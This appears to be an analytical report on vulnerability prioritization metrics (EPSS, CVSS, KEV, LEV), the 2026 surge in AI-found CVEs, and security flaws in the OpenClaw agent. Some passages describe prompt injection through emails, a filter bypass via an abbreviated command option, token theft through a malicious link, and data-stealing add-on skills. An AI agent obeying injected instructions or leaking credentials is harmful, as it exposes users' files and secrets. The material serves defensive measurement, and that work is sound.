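### Coverage and efficiency

Any rule for choosing flaws to fix can fail by missing flaws that attackers use or by wasting work on flaws that they ignore. Two ratios measure these failures:

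**coverage = attacked flaws that the rule flags ÷ all attacked flaws**

**efficiency = attacked flaws that the rule flags ÷ all flaws that the rule flags**

Suppose attackers use 50 out of 1,000 flaws, and a rule flags 100 flaws, including 30 of those 50. The rule's coverage is 60% (30 of 50) and its efficiency is 30% (30 of 100). Flagging all 1,000 would raise coverage to 100% but cut efficiency to 5%. A fair comparison therefore holds either the workload or the coverage constant. The first two rows below come from Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, and the other four come from the December 2022 test.

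| Rule | Share of CVEs flagged | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| EPSS version 4, set to similar coverage | 6% | about 75% | 47% |
| CVSS 9.1 or higher | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS version 3, set to similar workload | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| On CISA's KEV list | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
| Attack code in Metasploit, a public hacking toolkit | about 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |

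A team using EPSS version 4 would have had less than an eighth of the work for about the same coverage. However, these results come from the model's developers, who tested it on the same kind of sensor data they used to train it.

Martinuz and Ceravolo tested EPSS version 4 against a different outcome, whether CISA added a CVE to its KEV list. They selected the top 5% of CVEs by EPSS and by CVSS 30 days after publication, then counted how many in each group were added in the next 180 days. For CVEs published from mid-March to December 2025, the EPSS group included 16 of the 40 later listed and the CVSS group included 5. For the first quarter of 2026, the CVSS group included 4 of 11 and the EPSS group included 3. The CVSS results depended partly on how ties were broken, because far more CVEs scored 9.8 than could fit within the 5% limit. The most favorable tie-breaking would have raised the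 CVSS count to only 9 for 2025, but the 2026 count could have ranged from 1 to 5.

EPSS clearly performed better in 2025, but the 2026 sample is too small to show which score is better. Even together, the two scores missed more than half of the later listings in each period. The test was hard for EPSS because it measured official listings within six months, while EPSS forecasts attempted attacks within 30 days. The test also excluded flaws that CISA had listed before the scores were used to pick flaws. The 2025 group had 92 of these, more than twice the number left to predict.

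### Calibration and adding up the scores

Coverage and efficiency measure whether a model ranks flaws usefully, while calibration measures whether its probabilities are accurate. If EPSS gives 1,000 flaws a score of 2% each and is well calibrated, the sensors should record attacks on about 20 of them in the next 30 days. If attacks on different flaws were independent, chance would usually keep the number between 11 and 29. A result of 60 would suggest that the true probability was nearer 6%. Which 20 flaws attackers will choose cannot be predicted from the scores, and a calibrated model can even be useless for prioritizing flaws. For example, if attackers use 2% of all flaws each month, a model that gives every flaw a score of 2% is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank them.

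Jacobs and colleagues grouped the version 3 scores and found that predicted and observed rates matched closely. They also reported a Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, of 0.0162, where 0 is perfect. Low Brier scores are easy to get when attacks are rare. Sensors recorded attacks on about 4% of flaws that month, so giving every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.04, and the model's score was roughly 60% lower than that.

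Calibrated probabilities can be added to estimate how many flaws will be attacked. This sum is a more useful warning than a flaw count because a surge of trivial findings would hardly change it. If researchers file 1,000 new CVEs with scores of 0.1% each, the count rises by 1,000, but the expected number of attacked flaws rises by only one.

EPSS scores still depend partly on how much attention a flaw receives. In version 3, the most influential single input was the number of references in a flaw's CVE entry, and the most influential category of input was published attack code. Publicity can be a good predictor because attackers read public advisories and copy published code. But if AI tools began producing attack code for thousands of flaws that no attacker wanted to use, their scores could be too high until someone retrained the model. Attackers might also plant misleading information online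 or deliberately use flaws with low scores, although Jacobs and colleagues knew of no evidence that either had happened.

### Attacks outside the sensors' reach

A signature can detect only the attacks it was written to detect. Most of the sensors behind version 3 monitored internet-facing networks, so they were poorly placed to detect attacks on medical devices, cars or industrial equipment. They also could not distinguish criminals from researchers scanning for the same flaw, although Jacobs and colleagues thought researchers accounted for little of the activity. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) argues that these limits bias EPSS towards flaws that sensors commonly detect. The limits also affect the published test results, because the reported coverage of 90.4% is a share of only those flaws whose attacks the sensors detected.

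KEV lists require stronger evidence but are much shorter. CISA's had 1,228 entries in December 2024, about 0.5% of all CVEs. To qualify, a flaw must have a CVE number, an available fix or workaround, and relevance to US government systems or critical infrastructure. The list's coverage was 5.9% in December 2022. Some of the missing flaws were outside its scope, and others may have had only failed attempts, so the figure doesn't mean that CISA overlooked the other 94%. Even so, a flaw that isn't on the list may have been attacked.

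EPSS also forecasts whether a flaw will be attacked anywhere, not whether a particular organisation will be. If a server has 35 unpatched flaws with EPSS scores of 2% each, the chance that sensors somewhere in the world will record an attempt against at least one of those flaws is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%, assuming independence. Jacobs and colleagues suggest this kind of calculation for a single device, but the result isn't the chance that the server will be attacked, since it might sit behind a firewall or hold nothing worth stealing. EPSS doesn't account for an organisation's defences or the damage an attack would do, and FIRST's *What is EPSS?* warns users never to treat it as a risk score.

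### NIST's estimate of past attacks

Old EPSS scores may also help to estimate how many attacked flaws are missing from KEV lists. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a white paper from NIST, proposed a metric called LEV for the probability that somebody has already observed an attack on a flaw. It divides the flaw's history into 30-day periods and uses the EPSS score (p) from the start of each:

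**LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)**

Each bracket is the chance that no attack is observed in one period, so their product is the chance that none is observed in any period. (If the last period is shorter than 30 days, the formula reduces its score in proportion.) One of the paper's examples is a flaw in SupportCandy, a WordPress plugin. Its EPSS score was around 5% for most of the 20 periods and never exceeded 16%, but its LEV was 70%.

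Adding up LEV values gives the expected number of attacked flaws. For the 66,125 CVEs published since version 3 began, Mell and Spring calculated 1,006, or 1.5%. For all CVEs the figure was 14.6%, though it relies on older and less accurate scores. They also found several hundred flaws with a LEV of almost 100%, many of which were missing from the KEV lists they checked. But LEV can't replace those lists, because even a threshold as low as 10% caught no more than 60% of the flaws on CISA's list.

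Mell and Spring's description of LEV as a lower bound is doubtful. They reason that a past attack makes further attacks more likely than EPSS scores indicate. But EPSS leaves out recent attacks because it has no data on whether they occurred, which is different from treating them as not having occurred. For example, if 100 flaws each have a score of 5% and attackers use only the same five every month, the scores are perfectly calibrated. After 20 months, attackers have used five flaws, but the formula gives every flaw a LEV of 64%, which implies 64 attacked flaws.

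Attackers keep targeting the same flaws. Sensors recorded attacks on almost 8,000 flaws in December 2022 alone, about two-thirds of the number they had recorded in six and a half years. LEV could therefore be far too high for flaws with a long run of moderate scores. Mell and Spring acknowledge that the formula might amplify errors if its assumption of independence is wrong, and that its margin of error is unknown. NIST was looking for companies whose attack records could be used to test it.

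### What EPSS could learn about agents

EPSS is most useful when an attack on an agent resembles an attack on any other server, as with the Langflow flaw. It can also score the CVEs filed against agent products such as OpenClaw. It can't score a weakness with no CVE number, which excludes many cases of prompt injection, and it doesn't apply when an agent causes damage through its own mistake.

EPSS might underestimate the likelihood of prompt injection attacks even if every such weakness had a CVE number. The malicious instructions may arrive as ordinary sentences in an email, and an attacker can reword them endlessly, so there may be no fixed pattern for a signature to match. If sensors miss most of these attacks, the model's training data will include few of them, and its low scores for these flaws will be poor evidence of safety.

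A forecast for agents could instead cover a whole class of weakness. In *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild*, Mell, Bojanova and Cardoso Galhardo (2024) estimated the chance that attackers would exploit each of 130 types of weakness in conventional software over a 30-day period. An agent version might estimate how likely an office assistant that reads outside email is to receive a malicious instruction in the next month, and how likely the assistant is to follow it. These probabilities need separate estimates because a new model could follow malicious instructions less often even if attacks remained just as frequent.

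Companies that run agents would have to supply the data, since network sensors can't. Their logs would need to record what the user asked each agent to do, what the agent read and what it then did. An unexpected action, such as sending files to an unfamiliar address, may be easier to detect than the wording that caused it. Companies would also have to report their exposure, such as how many agents they ran and how many outside messages those agents read.

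## The doubling of CVE filings in 2026

One test of a leading indicator is whether it holds steady when discovery effort changes. The whole CVE list went through something close to this test in 2026, when AI made flaws much easier to find within a few months. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies and open-source projects search their code with its Mythos model. Microsoft and OpenAI launched bug-hunting systems in May.

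In a natural experiment, an outside event changes one cause and leaves the others roughly alone. The doubling in 2026 is an imperfect example. Much of the code that people searched was old, so its quality can't have changed much, and the increase can show how strongly the CVE count responds to searching. Mozilla, for example, used Anthropic's models to look for long-standing bugs in Firefox's browser engine and fixed 271 for a single release. But attackers could use AI too, so the threat may also have changed.

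### How far filings rose

Google's threat intelligence group counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January and 10,740 in August, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report in The Record. VulnCheck's count for the year reached 100,222 on 13 November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. By either count, the daily rate of filings was well over twice that of 2025.

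Forecasters did not predict this increase, although they had done well the year before. FIRST had put the top of its range for 2025 at 50,000 CVEs, and by its own count the year ended at 49,972, Computer Weekly reported. In June 2026, FIRST raised its projection for the year to about 66,000 because CVEs were running 46.3%, or 6,420, above the original forecast (Gamblin and Leverett, 2026, *The 2026 Vulnerability Forecast Update*). Those figures imply that the update was based on only about 20,000 CVEs, roughly four months' worth at January's pace, so most of the surge was still to come.

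In late September, CISA reported more than 67,000 CVEs so far that year, and experts were projecting 96,000 for the full year. The count had also passed that projection by mid-November. At August's pace, the count would have grown by only about 18,000 in those seven weeks, so filings probably accelerated again in the autumn, although CISA's figure may have been a few weeks old when it was reported.

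The growth was very uneven. Garrity's *The First CVE Wave* (2026) reports that by mid-May, CVEs in Google's Chrome browser were up 563% on the year before and those in Apache's software 170%, while GitHub had issued 476% more CVE numbers. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, compared with 309 a year earlier. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI-assisted searching. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) also attributes some of the growth to old flaws that GitHub and VulnCheck had added to their records, and to the increased amount of software in the world.

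### Two counts of attacked flaws

Attacks rose over the same period, but Google and VulnCheck give very different totals.

| | Google | VulnCheck |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Flaws both disclosed and exploited in the period | Flaws of any age with first evidence of exploitation in the period |
| 2025 | 127 | 884 |
| 2026 | 141 (January to August) | 495 (January to June); 1,363 by 13 November |

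Part of the gap comes from older flaws. Of VulnCheck's 884 flaws, 47.7%, or about 420, had 2025 CVE numbers (VulnCheck, 2026), which is still more than three times Google's figure. VulnCheck also draws on many more sources than Google, which counts exploitation that its own group has tracked. In the first half of 2026, 79 organisations were the first to report an attack on at least one flaw. Patchstack, a firm that specialises in WordPress security, was first most often. A third of the attacked flaws were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and most of those involved WordPress plugins. Both totals are therefore useful for following trends, but subtracting one from the other or combining them would not give a meaningful figure.

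### Did only attention grow?

Many people concluded in mid-2026 that the surge reflected more searching for flaws and no increase in danger. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarises FIRST's version of the argument. FIRST found far more disclosures but little change in the number of flaws that matter, meaning those on CISA's KEV list or with an EPSS score above 10%. In August, the summary of a podcast, *VulnCheck's State of Exploitation Report with Patrick Garrity* (Bressers, 2026), went further and said that the number of exploited flaws was not growing from year to year.

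VulnCheck's data for the first half of the year gave this view some support. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found 45% more CVEs than in the previous six months but only 10% more exploited flaws. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVEs fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The growth figures imply a ratio of about 1.8% in the second half of 2025.

By November, the ratio was still about 1.4%, but filings had grown greatly, so the number of exploited flaws had grown too. If the extra filings had come only from people finding flaws that attackers ignored, exploited flaws would have kept appearing at their 2025 rate and the ratio would have fallen much further. One can calculate how many flaws VulnCheck's list would have contained on 13 November in each case.

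| Assumption | Exploited flaws in 2026 | Ratio to new CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws continue at the 2025 rate | about 770 | 0.8% |
| Actual figures | 1,363 | 1.4% |
| Exploited flaws grow as fast as filings | about 1,840 | 1.8% |

The actual figure is a little over halfway between the two extremes. Most of the growth came after the half-year report. VulnCheck's total rose by 868 between the end of June and 13 November, or 6.4 flaws a day, compared with 2.7 a day in the first half. This comparison assumes that VulnCheck compiled both totals in the same way. If it did, the claim that exploitation wasn't growing was out of date by the autumn.

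*Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google's smaller count of exploited flaws also rose, averaging 10.5 a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026. This increase of about 70% nearly matched the growth in filings, which were roughly 75% to 80% above their 2025 average over the same eight months, judging by the National Vulnerability Database's total to late July and Google's figure for August.

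### Why the ratio is hard to interpret

Evidence of an attack often appears long after a flaw becomes public. Of the 495 flaws VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026, about 300 had been public for more than a month and 148 for more than a year. The ratio therefore compares attacks on mostly older flaws with the current period's filings. When filings jump, the ratio falls at first even if the new flaws are just as attractive to attackers as the old ones. The fall in early 2026 was therefore weak evidence that only attention had grown. Some of the flaws filed that autumn will probably turn out to have been exploited.

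Counts of exploited flaws are also biased in the other direction, because they depend on who is monitoring for exploitation. Garrity links a large rise from 2024 onwards to WordPress security firms, which began assigning many more CVE numbers to plugin flaws. VulnCheck itself, acting as a CNA, published the CVE entries for 34 of the 495 flaws. Better monitoring could explain some of the growth in 2026 too. The counts also do not measure how much damage the exploitation caused.

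Garrity also looked separately at flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of these 1,061 flaws, which is the 1.3% mentioned earlier. He concluded that they were about as likely to be exploited as any others, because the overall ratio was 1.4%. But that ratio includes attacks on old flaws, while the 1.3% is the exploited share of one specific group. A fairer comparison would be with all the flaws published in the first half of 2026, of which VulnCheck's figures imply that attackers had exploited at most about 345 of some 35,000, or 1%, by the end of June. AI-found flaws might therefore be somewhat more likely to be exploited than average, but with 14 cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%.

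Severity ratings are also inconclusive. Trend Micro (2026) reported that the share of critical flaws roughly halved as the total grew, as one would expect if people were searching more thoroughly and finding more minor bugs. But Google, which uses its own definition of high risk, found that high-risk disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, or from 2.6% to 3.3% of the total. Google partly attributed the increase to the timing of a few vendors' disclosures.

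### Faster attacks on published flaws

The median time between a CVE's publication and the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. A surge in filings can cause such a drop by itself, so the drop does not necessarily mean that attackers became faster.

Suppose that each month attackers exploit 40 flaws within weeks of publication and 60 flaws a year after publication, so the median delay is a year. If filings double, the next month attackers exploit 80 new flaws but still only 60 year-old ones, because those were published before the doubling. The median delay falls to a few weeks, although attackers have not become faster.

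Counting the flaws in each range of delays is more informative. The figures below come from the full version of Garrity's study, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), with the 2025 totals halved to make them comparable.

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025, average half-year | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 128 | 116 |
| 1 to 31 days after | 40 | 75 |
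| 32 to 365 days after | 114 | 156 |
| More than a year after | 160 | 148 |

Garrity emphasised that early exploitation had held steady, at roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication. Within that total, the number of flaws exploited at or before publication fell slightly, while the number exploited in the month afterwards nearly doubled. Filings were about 47% above the average half-year of 2025, which doesn't fully explain the near doubling, although with a count of 75, some of the increase could be due to chance.

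Google found a similar pattern. Zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows about them, rose only from about 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. Subtracting them from Google's totals leaves other exploited flaws, which rose from about 3 a month to 7. Google's researchers thought attackers might be using AI to compare software before and after a patch, work out what the patch fixed, and attack machines that hadn't installed it.

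A flaw in BeyondTrust's software shows how defensive searching can contribute to attacks. An AI agent built by Hacktron AI found the flaw on its own. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure in early 2026, and five more groups by the end of the first week. As with Langflow, disclosure helped attackers as well as defenders, so attention and risk can both help explain the surge. Whether the extra searching did more good than harm depends on how many attacks the repairs prevented, which neither study measures.

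### The people who process the reports

AI can find flaws much faster than people can check and repair them. Anthropic's public record of flaws its models have found in open-source software shows the resulting backlog in unusual detail. The May figures come from Garrity and from Openwall (2026), a security mailing list that quoted the record. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Stage | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
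|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number reported and not yet patched tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. The almost 38,000 candidates had led to only 230 CVE numbers. About 33,000 of them had not reached a maintainer, a number equal to about two-thirds of all CVEs published in 2025. Anthropic says human review limits the rate of reporting.

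Many of these candidates will never become CVEs. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws that had already been reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. Of the 7,349 findings Anthropic had listed individually, it had marked 1,654 as duplicates and withdrawn 419, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Maintainers also rated findings as less severe than Anthropic's model did. Among findings with both ratings as of September, the model had rated 91.5% critical or high and maintainers only 51.3%, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

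Critics often cite VulnCheck's count of 217 repairs, which includes only individual entries marked as fixed, while Anthropic's summary page gives 629. Garrity had found a similar mismatch in September, between 202 and 421, and nobody has publicly reconciled the figures. Neither figure covers everything Glasswing achieved. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco also find and quietly patch flaws in their own products, and that Anthropic's record omits these.

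When there are more candidate flaws than reviewers can check, the CVE count partly measures how fast the reviewers work. A company can raise its count by hiring more of them, and Help Net Security notes that a dip often means staff were on holiday or ill. The National Vulnerability Database also has a growing workload. Its annual submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and submissions in the first three months of 2026 were a third higher than in the same period a year earlier.

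Some projects have changed their procedures to cope. From 26 October 2026, the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, accepted private reports only for flaws of high or critical severity and asked people to post the rest publicly. More than 90% of the reports received in recent years were below that level. The number of private reports to curl would therefore fall steeply after October without any change in the software.

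### Comparing agent flaws between 2025 and 2026

Because of these changes, a rise in agent CVEs between 2025 and 2026 does not necessarily mean that agents became more dangerous. CVEs of all kinds more than doubled, so if an agent product's count doubled, it grew slightly less than average. Dividing by the overall growth is only a partial correction, because the surge affected some kinds of software much more than others.

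Many agent tools, like Langflow, are open-source projects hosted on GitHub, and the number of CVEs GitHub issued had risen almost sixfold by mid-May. Suppose a group of such tools had 20 CVEs in early 2025 and 100 in early 2026. That fivefold rise looks alarming next to a doubling of the whole list, but it is slightly smaller than the rise in CVEs issued by GitHub. The comparison would need a control group of ordinary software of similar age and popularity, searched for vulnerabilities with the same tools.

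Counting only exploited flaws avoids some of this problem. VulnCheck identified 28 in AI products in the first half of 2026, and these are better evidence of danger than the filings. But such counts also depend on monitoring. A comparison between years also has to give each year's flaws the same length of time to be attacked, and flaws published in October 2026 have had little time so far.

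## OpenClaw and the hundreds of CVEs filed against one agent

Hundreds of the CVEs filed in 2026 concern a single agent, OpenClaw. It is a free, open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. OpenClaw passes each message to a language model, which can then run commands, read and write files, control a web browser and use the passwords and keys stored on the machine.

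An Austrian developer released OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot, according to *ASTELD*, a framework for classifying agents (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026). It became Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised a trademark concern, and OpenClaw two days later. Within four days of the second name change, 60,000 GitHub users had starred (bookmarked) the project. By 3 March it had 250,829 stars, more than any other software project on GitHub. Its founder had joined OpenAI in February and announced that a foundation would take over the project.

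### From 73 advisories to 535

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes three waves of advisories. A coordinated audit produced 73 between 31 January and 16 February. Another 150 followed by the end of February, while developers were still merging fixes for the earlier ones. The project's page listed 255 on 10 March, and the total reached 470 by 15 April. On 30 April it was 535, according to *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post by the OpenClaw project. The pace peaked at more than twelve a day in late February and fell to about four a day in the second half of April.

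The project received far more reports than it published. Between 10 January and 30 April, people filed 1,309 reports, and the maintainers closed 746 (57%) as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 reports marked critical. In a typical invalid report, the reporter noted that the agent runs commands and concluded that attackers could run commands too.

The maintainers have an obvious interest in rejecting reports, and they judge reports by their own rules. OpenClaw's security policy assumes one trusted person per agent. If a team shares an agent in a group chat and one member tricks it into reading another's files, the maintainers consider that expected behaviour. A company using the agent in Slack might well call it a flaw. The count of 535 therefore depends on what the maintainers define as a vulnerability, as well as on the code.

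### The request to number 170 flaws at once

CVE numbers came much more slowly than GitHub advisories. On 15 February, when about 73 advisories were public, AKAOMA's *openclaw CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* (2026) listed five CVEs. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) explains that a maintainer can publish a GitHub advisory without asking anyone, but a CVE requires a CVE Numbering Authority, a standard set of data and a wait, so many projects request one later or never. Anthropic's record of its models' findings shows the same gap, with more than twice as many GitHub advisories (503) as CVEs by November. Most companies' scanning and patching tools rely on CVE numbers, so they may miss a flaw that has only a GitHub advisory.

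VulnCheck, itself a CNA, called "DIBS" on 170 OpenClaw advisories in a single request. CNAs use this informal signal to tell one another that they intend to evaluate a flaw and perhaps assign it a CVE. VulnCheck explained that clients had asked about the advisories and that it wanted the flaws to have CVEs before attackers exploited them. It had already written to two maintainers. One did not answer, and the other replied that GitHub advisories were fine for now.

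MITRE refused the request, saying that DIBS was for a particular vulnerability that met the CVE rules and that a CNA could not use it to mark a whole supplier as "hot". VulnCheck conceded that a mass request was probably the wrong format. Some security professionals thought MITRE was being pedantic towards a firm that had offered to do the work. Others asked why a flaw with a public advisory needed a CVE number.

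VulnCheck later assigned CVE numbers to most of the flaws anyway. The *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026), an independent project, listed about 80 CVEs on 11 March, and more than half of them were dated 5 March. One of these is CVE-2026-28452, a flaw in how OpenClaw unpacked archives. GCVE's *CVE-2026-28452* (2026) lists VulnCheck as the assigner and shows that the flaw had been public since 15 February. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked* (2026), a hostile but detailed analysis, counted 413 CVE records naming OpenClaw by 6 May. VulnCheck had assigned 376 of them (91%), GitHub 34 and MITRE 3. The rise in OpenClaw's CVEs that spring therefore largely reflects when one company, prompted by its clients, worked through a backlog.

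The same analysis suggests that one large group of advisories had a single origin. GitHub's advisory database gained 39 OpenClaw entries on 17 April. Many credited both an established researcher and an account called KeenSecurityLab. Twenty advisories also credited an account created eight days earlier, which had no other activity and which GitHub labelled as a tool. The analyst inferred that one person had run an automated tool and that KeenSecurityLab was a placeholder.

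The evidence for a tool is fairly good, but the second inference is weaker. Tencent has a well-known research team, Keen Security Lab, and the OpenClaw maintainers say Tencent's internal security team shares its findings with them, so the batch may have come from an organised corporate audit. In either case, the 39 discoveries came from one search and were not independent.

### Why trackers gave such different totals

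By early summer, the published totals varied enough to support almost any argument. The table adds three public trackers to the figures above: Exploit Intel's *openclaw*, Radical Notion's *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities* and WatchStack's *openclaw*.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 535 | Advisories published by the project | OpenClaw |
| Early May | 113 | Advisories in GitHub's central database | flyingpenguin |
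| 6 May | 413 | CVE records naming OpenClaw | flyingpenguin |
| Late May | 477 | "Tracked vulnerabilities" | Exploit Intel |
| June | 401 | CVE records for the installable package | Radical Notion |
| June | 992 | "Total CVEs" | WatchStack |

Much of the gap between 113 and 535 exists because an advisory on a project's own page can take a long time to reach GitHub's central database. Only 39 of the 113 entries in that database had a CVE number, although hundreds of OpenClaw CVEs existed by then.

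The largest CVE total for OpenClaw probably counts most flaws twice. WatchStack's *Vendor Vulnerability Index* gives OpenClaw 936 CVEs, but the counts in its severity classes add up to only 487. The source data also contains duplicates. The security firm Corgea lists several GitHub entries whose titles begin "Duplicate Advisory".

Inconsistent product names cause errors in the other direction. The independent tracker advises people to search for "clawdbot", "moltbot" and "clawhub" as well as "openclaw", because some records still use the old names. Others use the name of a plugin. In September, for example, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) described a missing permission check in a product called "openclaw slack".

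Some pages also give inconsistent counts. The independent tracker's heading gave 11 CVEs, but the list below it had about 80. imfht's *openclaw* page, from late July, gives 581 in its heading and 428 in its description. Such figures can end up in research. Li and colleagues report "100+ tracked advisories and 10+ published CVEs" by April, though they note that other summaries had larger tallies.

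### Where the flaws lay

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the 470 advisories by the part of OpenClaw each affected and compared them with an earlier set of 190 from February.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories by April | Share in February | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, which connects all the other parts | 121 | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| Connections to messaging apps | 119 | 18.4% | 25.3% |
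| Checks on which commands may run | 77 | 24.2% | 16.4% |
| Tools, such as the browser and file access | 69 | 21.1% | 14.7% |
| Sandbox, which isolates the agent's actions | 39 | 8.9% | 8.3% |
| Plugins and add-on skills | 28 | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| Text that the language model reads | 11 | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Other | 6 | 0% | 1.3% |

Most of these vulnerabilities are ordinary programming mistakes. OpenClaw supported 15 messaging platforms, and each connection had its own code for checking who could give the agent commands. The Nextcloud Talk code checked the sender's display name, so an attacker could get past it by taking an approved user's name. Similar mistakes in other connections each received a separate advisory, an example of abstraction bias.

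The command checks also failed repeatedly because OpenClaw identified dangerous commands by their text, and the same command can be written in many ways. For instance, it blocked the option "--compress-program" but not the abbreviation "--compress-prog", which the computer also accepted. That flaw received a CVSS score of 9.9. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw's main weakness was that it had no single place for deciding whom and what to trust. Each part made its own decisions, so fixing one did not fix the others.

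Only 11 advisories concern the text that the model reads, where prompt injection occurs. This count is a poor measure of how often such attacks succeed, because many cases of prompt injection are never filed as vulnerabilities.

### Attacks, exposed machines and malicious add-ons

As of mid-June, CISA's KEV list contained none of OpenClaw's CVEs, according to WatchStack and Radical Notion. VulnCheck's KEV list has included one, CVE-2026-25253, since 19 February, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026). With this flaw, if a user opened a malicious link, OpenClaw would send an access token to an address in the link, and the attacker could use the token to take control of the agent. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, a notice to staff and students, described no confirmed widespread exploitation.

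EPSS gave this flaw a 0.09% chance of attack within 30 days, lower than the scores of about three-quarters of all CVEs. The low score is compatible with the KEV listing, because the sensors behind EPSS would probably miss this attack. It works through the victim's own browser, even when the agent accepts no connections from other machines.

The average EPSS score for OpenClaw's CVEs was 0.32%. At that average, between 400 and 490 CVEs give an expected one or two flaws attacked per month. This forecast is far less alarming than the CVE total, though the same blind spot could make it too low.

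Estimates of exposure are large but inconsistent. Three scans collected by Flyingpenguin found more than 30,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet in late January, 42,900 by 9 February and more than 135,000 by 12 February. Installations can hardly have tripled in three days, so the scans must have used different methods. clawspiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) attributes a later figure of about 245,000 to the security firm Cyera, but this is hard to compare with any of the earlier scans. In the largest February scan, 63% of installations required no authentication, such as a password or token. Such an installation is dangerous even if its software is fully patched, and it adds nothing to the CVE count.

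The best-documented danger came from add-ons. OpenClaw users can install "skills", packages of instructions and code, from a marketplace called ClawHub. In ClawHub's early weeks, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish one. The security firm Koi Security examined 2,857 skills in early February and found 341 malicious ones, about one in eight. It traced 335 to a single campaign, which mainly spread a program that steals passwords and other data from Macs. Li and colleagues put the later total at 1,184. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported further cases in late June, including two more data-stealing programs for Macs.

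CVEs rarely cover malicious skills, because a CVE describes a mistake in software and a malicious skill does what its author intended. Advisories about plugins and skills make up 6% of the 470 advisories, and most of them concern how OpenClaw installs and loads add-ons.

Counts of malicious skills do not measure how many people installed each one, and a single campaign can add hundreds of entries. Automated scanners also raise false alarms. In one month, the OpenClaw maintainers handled around 460 appeals from authors whose skills a scanner had wrongly flagged.

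### Popularity or design

One explanation for OpenClaw's hundreds of reported flaws is that its fame attracted an unusual number of people looking for them. The maintainers call every CVE against it a "career trophy". A few of these people had a large effect on the count. Fort, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, reports that his company's AI system found 15 of the first 73 published flaws in about two weeks. According to oolong-tea-2026's *Eight Critical Bugs, One Day*, a single researcher filed eight flaws on 19 March, each with a CVSS score of at least 9 and a proposed fix.

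The training company SecDim rejects this explanation in *Dangerous by Default* (2026). It compares OpenClaw with LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, and Ollama, a program for running language models locally. Both were also very popular on GitHub, yet LangChain had about 20 CVEs in more than three years and Ollama had about 15 in more than two years. OpenClaw had 104 advisories in 18 days. SecDim attributes the difference to OpenClaw's design rather than the attention it received.

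The comparison is weaker than it looks because it counts advisories for OpenClaw but CVEs for the other products, and only 28 of OpenClaw's 104 advisories had CVE numbers. Even so, 28 CVEs in 18 days is over 90 times LangChain's average rate. But LangChain became popular in 2023, before AI tools made flaws much easier to find. Comparing CVEs filed against all three products in the same weeks of 2026 would be fairer.

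OpenClaw and LangChain are also different kinds of product. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that LangChain is a library that developers build into their own programs. If one of those programs fails to check who is sending it messages, the flaw belongs to that program and doesn't add to LangChain's count. OpenClaw is a complete program, so every such mistake counts against it. This difference explains some of the gap in CVEs, but it also makes OpenClaw riskier to install, because any failed check can give an attacker the user's files, passwords and command line.

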